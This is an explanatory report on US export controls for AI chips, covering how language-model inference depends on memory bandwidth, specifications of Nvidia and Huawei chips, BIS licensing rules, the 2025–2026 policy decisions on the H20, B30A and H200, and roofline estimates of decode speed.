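# Inference chips and memory bandwidth in the design of AI export controls

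## How AI chips run language models and how export rules classify them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls, based the rules mainly on computing speed, or how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. Chip makers responded with compliant chips, which fall below the thresholds in force at the time of sale. The best known is the H20 from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. It has about 15 percent of the computing speed of the H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, but its memory is larger and faster.

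A chip that runs a language model often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and AI companies now use much of their hardware to run models as well as to train them. Officials, chip makers and analysts have argued over whether export controls should also cover memory, and by what measure. The argument is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a chip does while a model generates text, and what an export licence is.

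### What happens when a model writes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input and output are tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training uses data to adjust the weights so that the model gains abilities. Inference is the process of running the trained model to produce output.

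In most training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. This usually makes arithmetic the bottleneck. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore evaluates chips for training by processing speed and chips for inference by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

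Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that inference has two phases, which strain the hardware differently. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Much like training, this involves big matrix multiplications with plenty of data reuse, and compute limits its speed. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Token 101 depends on token 100, so the chip cannot start on it until token 100 is finished.

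A model's weights are far too large to stay on the processor, so at each decode step the chip reads them all from memory again, overwriting each batch with the next. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, generating one token takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition per weight. Nvidia's H200 could finish these in 0.07 milliseconds at its rated speed. Reading the 70 gigabytes of weights at the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second takes about 15 milliseconds, some 200 times as long, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the step.

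Operators recover much of this waste by serving many requests together. The number of requests a chip serves at the same time is the batch size, and with a batch of 50, one pass over the weights yields 50 tokens instead of one. But there is a second thing to read, and batching does not help with it. For every token so far, each layer of the model has computed vectors called keys and values, which later tokens consult in order to take account of earlier text. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the chip stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Every conversation has its own. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, at 16-bit precision, as

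2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for keys plus values and the last for two bytes per number. (A head is one of several parallel units in a layer that do this looking back.) For Meta's Llama 3 70B the formula works out at about a third of a megabyte per token. That is 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000. Ten users with contexts of the longer kind would need 429 gigabytes of cache, three times what the weights occupy in the same format, and decode rereads each user's cache for every token it gives that user.

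Developers can shrink both the weights and the cache in software. The older model GPT-3 has two and a half times the weights of Llama 3 70B, but at equal context length its cache would be about 14 times as large, because Llama lets groups of attention heads share their keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek compressed the cache further, to what Patel and Singh estimate is roughly a tenth of the size of the original design. Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 also reduces the data a chip must read from memory. The value of fast memory therefore depends partly on the model, so the effect of a fixed numerical limit on chips changes as developers change their models.

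### Four properties of a chip

A chip's compute is the rate at which it does arithmetic. Manufacturers give it in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS), a figure that means little unless the number format is also stated. FP16, FP8 and FP4 represent each number with 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits allow more operations per second but reduce accuracy somewhat.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. Mixture-of-experts models show how this differs from memory capacity, the amount of data the memory holds, because the chip must store all of a model's weights but routes each token through only some of them. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. At 16 bits per weight, the chip must hold 93 gigabytes but reads only about 26 to produce a single token. Capacity also affects speed indirectly, because the space left after loading the weights limits the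 size of the KV caches and therefore the batch size. IFP notes that the weights of Llama 2 70B leave an H100 little room for cache, and that the larger memory of the H200 roughly doubles throughput on that model.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside its package. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so several chips must split the work and pass results back and forth. Nvidia links its chips with NVLink. It sells the H200 in linked groups of 8 and its newer Blackwell chips in groups of up to 72. The larger groups help most when a large mixture-of-experts model has to answer quickly.

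Processors use different kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. GDDR, the memory used in gaming cards, is slower and cheaper, and sits further away on the circuit board with a narrower connection. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia began using HBM in its data centre chips in 2016. Its desktop cards still rely on GDDR. HBM and GDDR are both forms of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SRAM is very fast memory built into the processor itself, where it takes up space that could otherwise hold arithmetic units. A typical AI chip has room for only tens of megabytes of SRAM, used as cache. A few companies, such as Groq and Cerebras, have built chips around large amounts of SRAM to avoid fetching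 data from outside memory altogether.

Compute has improved much faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed in Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A new chip generation that doubles arithmetic speed without improving memory does little to speed up decode.

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has built a product line around the distinction between prefill and decode. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of the company's chairmen, announced two chips with the same processor die but different memory. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, uses cheap memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Ascend 950DT, for decode and training, has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

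### The chips compared

The US rules measure compute as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest of the resulting products. The H20 performs 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The table lists TPP and the other three properties for the chips that matter most in the dispute. A dagger marks a commonly quoted manufacturer's figure with no source given in the text.

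| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Interconnect bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35† | 80† | 0.9† |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3.35† | 80† | 0.4† |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0† | 96 | 0.9† |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141† | 0.9† |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900† | 6.0† | 256† | 0.9† |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 8.0 | 288† | 1.8† |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500–12,800 | 3.2 | 128† | 0.8 |
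| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | 144 | 2.0 |

The Nvidia TPP values follow from operation rates that IFP lists. The B300's TPP is a range because IFP gives 13.5 quadrillion FP4 operations per second for the chip in an eight-chip server and 15 quadrillion for the GB300, the version that Nvidia pairs with its own central processor. IFP warns that TPP overstates the performance of chips that support FP4, since it counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 one even when the job can't use FP4. The B300 is about two and a half times as fast as the H200 at FP8, but its TPP is closer to three and a half times as high.

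The figures in Huawei's rows are rougher. Xu said a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips performs 300 quadrillion operations per second, or about 780 trillion per chip. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a Chinese report that the chip performs about 800 trillion operations per second at FP16 and has 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The interconnect figure comes from Xu's remark that the 950 series has 2.5 times the interconnect bandwidth of the 910C. Nvidia's and AMD's interconnect figures count traffic in both directions, but Xu did not say whether Huawei's does.

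The Ascend 950DT is the newest Huawei decode chip available to customers. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service in China on 30 September 2026 and to customers abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes 950DT clusters already running in Shanghai and Shantou. Its successor, the Ascend 960DT, should follow in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

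Huawei announced the 950DT figures a year before launch, and they may overstate what the chip will deliver, because its sister chip, the 950PR, fell short of its announced specifications. Huawei promised 128 gigabytes of memory and 2 quadrillion FP4 operations per second for the 950PR. The card it shipped in early 2026 has 112 gigabytes and performs 1.56 quadrillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, and TrendForce put its bandwidth at 1.4 terabytes per second instead of 1.6.

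Two comparisons in the table recur throughout the dispute. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. The 950DT has over a third less TPP than its predecessor, the 910C, but more memory bandwidth and a much faster interconnect. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the change from the 910C to the 950DT a decline and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips. He may be right about the factories, but the 950DT is, on paper, better for decode.

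A chip's specifications give only its theoretical performance. The 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, but McGuire cites DeepSeek's researchers, who concluded that it delivers about 60 percent of the H100's performance.

### How a US export control works

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology that are sensitive enough to control, and each entry has a code called an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical items. The entry's paragraphs separate the most powerful chips (3A090.a) from a less powerful tier (3A090.b), and a later paragraph covers HBM sold as a component. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them.

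When BIS rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, it classified processors by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Memory bandwidth entered the rules for finished chips later and by other means. McGuire therefore oversimplifies in writing that the controls ban any chip that exceeds a limit on either TPP or memory bandwidth.

Listing an item creates a licence requirement that depends on the item's destination, rather than an outright ban. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, includes China. A company that wants to ship a listed chip there applies to BIS, and officials decide under a stated review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the particular chip, buyer and use. Officials can therefore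 open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing any threshold on the list. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved some chips bound for China, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with conditions.

BIS can also restrict exports without changing its published rules. It can inform a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination, even if the list would not require one. The letter binds the company at once, with no public notice or comment period. Nvidia received one in April 2025 for the H20, which was still below the compute thresholds. The company told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

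Other controls depend on how a chip is used, not where it is sent. As McGuire noted, Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips in foreign data centres in December 2025. An interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS has settled the final text, changed this on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another D:5 country. The rule also extends the ordinary licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

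The same rule tightens a different presumption, about how chips are classified. Factories that make or package advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved must presume that the chips belong under 3A090.a, and Morrison Foerster reports that the factories now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

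## Deciding what to deny: the case for and against restricting inference hardware

Whether export rules should restrict a chip like the H20 depends on what the rules are for. Its weak compute makes it look fairly safe to sell if the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models, but its fast memory makes it a poor choice to export if the purpose is to limit how much AI China can run. American officials have described both purposes at different times, and since 2025 some have added a third, to keep Chinese companies buying American chips.

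### Denying large-scale training

Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, stated the narrow aim most clearly. In December 2023 she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", since most of them would go to commercial uses (Cyprus Mail, 2023). She made an exception for the chips with the most processing power, which would let China train frontier models, the most capable of their day. This aim requires a limit on compute but not on memory.

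Raimondo had been blunter nine days earlier at a defence forum, where she said, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023).

BIS's own statements are also mixed on whether the controls target only training or inference as well. In October 2023 it was responding to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit under the 2022 limits, mainly by slowing their interconnect. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS objected that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The law firm Baker McKenzie likewise describes the revised parameters as ensuring that the control list covers chips for AI training. But in the Federal Register (2023) BIS said the danger came from China using advanced chips in both the "development and deployment" of AI models for military advantage, and deploying a model means running it. McGuire, writing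 in December 2025, also says the 2022 rules were meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale.

It is a little unfair to say that the government only ever cared about training. BIS used training to decide where to set the limit, and the H20 fell below it. A compute limit restricts some inference as a side effect, though it affects prefill much more than decode.

### Denying inference as well

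*Ban the H20*, a guest essay by Venkat Somala for the newsletter ChinaTalk, made one of the fullest cases for stricter controls. Somala, a former staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that the controls assumed better models came from bigger training runs, and that three changes had made this assumption outdated.

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and they tend to answer better when they write more. Their output can also be used to train the next model, which then reasons better and produces better data. Agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, need inference for as long as they work. Automated researchers would run experiments and propose new model designs, and a country with more inference capacity could run more of them at once. The case for restricting inference hardware depends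 mostly on automated research, because it could compound a modest lead in inference into a large lead in capability.

IFP reached the same conclusion in early 2025, when it urged BIS to block a pending Chinese order for H20s. It added that developers now also use inference chips during model development, to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. It proposed that BIS either restrict any data centre chip packaged with HBM of a kind that already needs a licence when sold separately, or add memory bandwidth to the existing compute parameters. Either rule could cover the H20, though IFP thought the first was simpler and the second easier to adjust.

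Somala also argued that waiting to see whether inference mattered would mean acting too late. Export controls on AI hardware take one or two years to have an effect, he wrote, because buyers stock up beforehand and keep using what they have. The delay is longer for inference because, by his estimate, a chip one generation old may still deliver 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance. An H20 sold in 2025 would therefore stay useful for years.

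The same slow aging limits what a ban can do, because Chinese companies bought large numbers of A100, A800 and H800 chips before the rules closed those routes. Somala quotes an Alibaba Cloud researcher who said that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters are really collections of disconnected chips in different places. That is a serious handicap for training a large model but matters far less for inference, where a small group of chips can serve its own users without exchanging data with the rest. A ban on new inference chips would slow the growth of China's capacity, but the existing stock would keep running.

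A ban would also affect commercial uses, because a chip that runs a military planning system can also run a shopping assistant, and no hardware parameter separates the two. Raimondo's point about commercial use applies more strongly to inference than to training, because far more companies run models than build them. Supporters of a ban generally accept this effect because they see total capacity itself as the strategic asset, whatever each chip is used for.

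### Selling from behind the frontier

Nvidia argues that Chinese customers who cannot buy American chips buy from Huawei instead. Huawei then has more revenue to spend on better chips, and the customers' engineers learn to write software for its hardware rather than Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales to China also bring in money that an American company can spend on research.

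Members of the second Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning. White House AI adviser David Sacks argued in July 2025 that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with a weaker chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the same month that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers hooked on American technology, while keeping the best chips at home.

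Such a rule is harder to write than a ban. The exported chip has to be good enough that Chinese companies prefer it to Huawei's but weak enough to keep them behind American rivals, and both limits change over time. The rule would probably also need to cap the number of chips sold. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites a White House adviser who said in October 2025 that the administration would approve only less advanced chips such as the H20, in numbers that preserved the American lead in total compute.

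Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has defended a similar policy without giving the same reason for it. In PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), he says that the right restrictions on older chips are in place and that the government has now curtailed remote access. Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes him a week earlier as frustrated, because President Trump had made clear that China should not get "any Nvidia chips above H100s". He was complaining about Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms had gained access to Nvidia hardware. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but the decision belonged to Commerce.

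Bessent's phrase shows how much the choice of parameter matters. By then the government was licensing the H200 for China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but over 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

### Beijing's aim

The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American chips. Its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025. IFP reports that by October, regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. The official purpose was to promote domestic alternatives.

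This aim conflicts with the wishes of many Chinese companies, which want as much computing power as they can get now. It also means that Washington does not fully control the outcome, because an American licence permits a sale but Beijing decides whether the chips enter the country. A policy of selling chips that are behind the frontier therefore works only if Beijing lets them in, whereas, smuggling aside, a ban needs no Chinese cooperation.

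### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The H20 decision of April 2025 stopped exports of an inference chip, as those who wanted to deny inference had hoped, but it relied on a rule about computing power. BIS already barred exports of certain chips, including the H20, for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which its rules define partly by total computing power at one site. IFP had calculated that the pending order was so large that the buyers could stay under that limit only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 H20s in each. It thought this very unlikely, since AI companies gain so much from large sites. Shortly afterwards, by IFP's account, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports did breach the supercomputer restriction.

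The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. The same month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries a matter of national security. In August Trump confirmed an unusual arrangement under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The payment did not change what a buyer could do with the chip. It also fits poorly with the argument that Chinese sales pay for American research, because it sent part of the money to the Treasury.

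Discussion then turned to selling China a stronger chip. On 11 August, Trump said he would not sell China the flagship Blackwell but might allow a version with "30% to 50%" taken off. Nvidia's candidate was the B30A. The flagship B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, giving it half the performance at about half the price.

IFP objected that halving a chip's performance means little if its price halves too, because AI companies use clusters of thousands of chips and a Chinese company could buy twice as many. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with equal training performance. It expected the United States to acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if exports and smuggling both stopped. With B30A sales, that lead would shrink to less than four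 to one, and in the most aggressive scenario China would come out slightly ahead. These scenarios rest on assumed Chinese orders, and the largest assume no limit on sales. But the point about price holds at any volume, and it counts against any rule that defines "behind the frontier" as a percentage reduction in a single chip's performance.

In November 2025, Trump refused to allow exports of the B30A. On 8 December, his administration announced that it would allow exports of the H200 instead. McGuire attributes that choice partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. The three chips compare as follows, with the B30A's figures taken from its reported specifications.

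| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Licence requirement in April 2025, reversal in July |
| B30A | about 30,000 | 4.0 | Refusal in November 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Approval in December 2025 |

A compute limit set anywhere between the H200 and the B30A would match the export policy at the end of 2025. No memory bandwidth limit would do so, because the B30A, which Trump refused, has the same bandwidth as the H20 and less than the H200. McGuire adds that the H200 contains a type of HBM that American companies may not sell to China on its own.

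The H200 is behind the frontier mainly for training. IFP estimated in December 2025 that matching an American training cluster with H200s would cost about 50 percent more, assuming 8-bit arithmetic. For inference, it estimated that the H200 was roughly as cost-effective as Blackwell chips on many workloads, though Blackwell was up to five times as cost-effective on the workloads that suited it best. IFP attributed most of the thirtyfold advantage Nvidia had advertised to a per-chip comparison of Blackwell's best case with the H200's worst, which did not adjust for the H200's lower price. Blackwell's advantage could grow as developers learn to use its 4-bit arithmetic. Even so, anyone who wanted to deny inference would have had little reason to prefer the H200 to the B30A on memory grounds.

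A BIS spokesperson told PBS News that H200 applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements to qualify for the case-by-case review introduced in January 2026. By May, BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell under the policy.

Fewer chips reached China than the approvals allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports, and that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026 without Chinese permission to enter in bulk. That month Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

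Congress may yet take some of these decisions away from the administration. Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips bound for China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

### Can efficient software make up for missing chips?

Somala supported his case by noting that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's comparable o1. He calculated that if export controls left China with one fifteenth of America's hardware, a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency would still let China run twice as much inference as the United States.

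The weak point in the calculation is the 27, which matches the ratio of the two companies' list prices, $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $2.19 for R1. Prices include a profit margin, or sometimes a loss, so they don't reveal the chip-hours per answer that determine how much hardware each model needs. China needs a fifteenfold advantage to draw level, so if OpenAI's markup over its running costs was 1.8 times DeepSeek's, the Chinese lead disappears.

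The comparison depends heavily on which OpenAI model is used. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that it said matched o1 in maths, coding and science at a medium setting. It charged $4.40 per million output tokens, about twice R1's price. Replacing the thirtyfold advantage in Somala's formula with a twofold one cuts the estimate of China's inference by a factor of about fifteen, to less than a seventh of America's, though neither estimate measures hardware needs.

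Even a real efficiency gain gives one country an advantage only while the other lacks it. DeepSeek published its methods and released R1's weights, so American companies could adopt whatever they found useful. Once both countries use the same techniques, the ratio of their inference again matches the ratio of their hardware. Somala concedes that DeepSeek continued an existing decline in inference costs, but replies that Chinese laboratories could keep their next breakthrough secret. They could, and American laboratories already keep many of theirs secret, so it is difficult to say who is ahead. In October 2025, IFP judged that DeepSeek had shown it could match the efficiency of its American competitors, which would make the multiplier about one.

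The fifteenfold deficit was also an illustration, and correcting it partly favours Somala. IFP's 31-to-1 estimate for new chips in 2026 is based on processing power, and treats five Huawei 910Cs as equal to one B300. By memory bandwidth, two and a half 910Cs would equal one B300, so the gap in new hardware for decode might be only about half as large, though still wide.

DeepSeek's compression of the KV cache also complicates the case for controlling memory, because it makes compute the bottleneck more often on short and medium contexts. Somala notes that this widens the lead of the newest chips over older ones in those cases. It should also make the H20 less competitive there. With very long contexts, like those of agents and reasoning models, memory remains the bottleneck and the H20 is still attractive.

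These points do not refute the case for restricting the H20, which never depended on a thirtyfold advantage. If better software lets every chip produce more tokens, a company that loses access to a chip loses more output than it would have before.

### Does denial speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Most of the evidence from 2025 suggests that Huawei was short of chips to sell. The dependence argument assumes instead that Huawei is short of customers, so that a ban on Nvidia's chips would bring it new customers and Nvidia's return would take them away.

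IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processor dies in 2025. Because a larger share of China's dies are defective, IFP put the effective gap at 170 to 180 times, assuming that 12.5 percent of Huawei's dies were usable, compared with 60 percent of Nvidia's. The 12.5 percent figure is doubtful, since Somala reports that the 910C's yield had already reached 40 percent. But even with a 40 percent yield, IFP's calculation gives a gap of more than 50 times.

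The supply of HBM limited Huawei more than the supply of dies. McGuire cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked HBM. Nvidia expected to make four to five million chips that year. McGuire then gave Huawei a very generous forecast of 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even in that forecast, Huawei's total computing power fell from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are better and its output is also growing.

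All of these figures are estimates and may err in either direction. IFP points out that forecasts of Chinese production mostly come from models of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained TSMC processor dies and South Korean memory from Huawei's stockpiles. The forecasts could be too high if domestic production had barely begun, and would be too low if Chinese factories improved faster than outsiders could see.

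If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H20 or H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's total supply of AI chips and takes few sales from Huawei. That seems to me the strongest reply to Nvidia, at least over a year or two.

Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Scarcity lets Huawei charge more, and a market without Nvidia makes new Chinese factories a safer investment. IFP answers that Beijing guarantees that market anyway, through subsidies, procurement rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. Money also buys less because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. IFP would tighten those restrictions, starting with the lithography tools that print advanced chips.

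Beijing's conduct is the best evidence for Nvidia's side, because it would have little industrial reason to keep imports out if they did no harm to domestic chipmakers. In late 2025 McGuire called the refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win better chips, and IFP expected the restrictions to be short-lived or narrow if Beijing cared about keeping up in AI. Beijing then got access to a better chip, the H200, and blocked large-scale imports of it, although several big internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. It may be holding out for Blackwell, but that would mean denying its companies chips they want in the meantime, and self-reliance now looks like the simpler explanation.

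This supports Nvidia's theory more than its preferred policy. Chinese officials seem to believe that American chips would take sales from domestic ones, so they limit imports. Export licences cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on chips that Beijing won't let them buy.

The claim that Chinese sales fund American research depends on whether Nvidia can make more chips. IFP argued that in 2025 Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so an H20 for China used factory capacity that could have gone to a chip for an American buyer. If so, a ban changes who gets the chips and costs Nvidia little. But if suppliers can expand to meet Chinese orders, those orders bring in additional revenue, which can be large. China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

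Selling China chips that trail the frontier requires larger concessions as Huawei improves. When Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, the H20 had a quarter more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The newer Ascend 950DT equals the H20's bandwidth on paper, with 50% more memory and more than three times the TPP. Its successor, due in early 2027, should have twice the bandwidth of the H200, which neither McGuire nor IFP expected Huawei to match before the end of that year. Huawei may not be able to make many of these chips. But a company that can get one has little reason to want an H20, so Washington would have to keep offering better chips to keep the same customers.

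## Predicting inference speed from a chip's specifications

The H20 has somewhat faster memory than the H100 and less than a sixth of its compute. Which difference matters more depends on how many requests a chip serves at once, how long they are and which model it runs. Engineers estimate the combined effect on speed with the roofline model, which needs only a few figures from the data sheet. Export officials can use it too, before anyone outside the manufacturer has tested a chip.

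### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) set out the model in *Roofline*, for the general-purpose processors of the time. It treats a piece of work as a number of arithmetic operations and a number of bytes to fetch from memory. Dividing the operations by the chip's peak compute gives a compute time. Dividing the bytes by its memory bandwidth gives a memory time. A chip can fetch the next data while it works on the last, so the step takes the longer of the two times, not their sum:

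step time = max(operations ÷ peak compute, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

The arithmetic intensity of the work is the number of operations per byte fetched. A chip's ridge point is its peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth. Work with an intensity below the ridge point is memory-limited, so more compute would not speed it up, while work above it is compute-limited, so faster memory would not help. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upward to the ridge point and then stays flat at peak compute.

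At 8-bit precision, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 591 operations per byte. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists 296 trillion operations and 4.0 trillion bytes per second for the H20, which gives a ridge point of 74.

Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors that used the same memory. The newer one had just over four times the compute, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4, and programs with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the upgrade. Nvidia did roughly the reverse with the H20, removing most of the compute but keeping the memory fast, so work with an intensity below 74 should run at least as well as on an H100.

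The result is an upper limit on speed. The model assumes that a chip overlaps fetching and calculating perfectly, as Argonne National Laboratory (2025) notes in its training slides. According to the guide *Inference Arithmetic*, real systems running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reach 20 to 50 percent of their theoretical throughput. The ratio between two chips' predicted speeds is more useful than either prediction alone, provided both chips fall short by about the same proportion.

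### A 70-billion-parameter model on one chip

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, a decode step reads 70 GB of weights however many requests it serves, and does 140 billion operations per request, so the intensity is twice the batch size. The H20 becomes compute-limited near a batch size of 37 (half of 74), and the H100 near 295. The table gives the step time in milliseconds, ignoring the KV cache for now.

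| Batch size | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| 44 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| 256 | 121 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| 512 | 242 | 36.2 | 36.2 |

At batch size one, the H20 is about 19 percent faster than the H100 because its memory bandwidth is about 19 percent higher. In his case for a ban, Somala put the H20's advantage at 20 percent more tokens per second at low batch sizes and 25 percent less delay between tokens. The difference in bandwidth explains the first figure, but it accounts for only about a 16 percent reduction in delay.

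The H20's advantage disappears as the batch grows. Beyond 37 requests, each additional request adds about half a millisecond to the H20's step time, and the H100 catches up by a batch size of 44. The H100's step time stays constant until a batch size of 295, so at 256 the H100 is nearly six times as fast as the H20. At larger batch sizes, its lead levels off at 6.7 times, which is the ratio of the two chips' compute.

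The H200 has the same compute as the H100 but faster memory. Its ridge point is 412, and it becomes compute-limited near batch size 206. Under the roofline model, the H200 is faster than the H20 at every batch size. It is 20 percent faster at batch size one and almost seven times as fast at batch size 256.

### Adding the KV cache

Most of the larger batches in the table would not fit on a single chip, because every request also needs a KV cache. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, describes the weights as a fixed cost of each decode step and the cache as a variable one. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in its chapter *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, adds the two:

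step time = cache bytes ÷ bandwidth + max(weight operations ÷ peak compute, weight bytes ÷ bandwidth)

The times add up because each layer of the model reads the cache and then applies its weights. The cache term leaves out compute time because the textbook treats attention, the operation that reads the cache, as always memory-limited. That is right for most models. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) puts the intensity of attention in its original form at about one operation per byte. Llama's grouped version performs about eight with a 16-bit cache. A larger batch does not change these figures because each request has its own cache.

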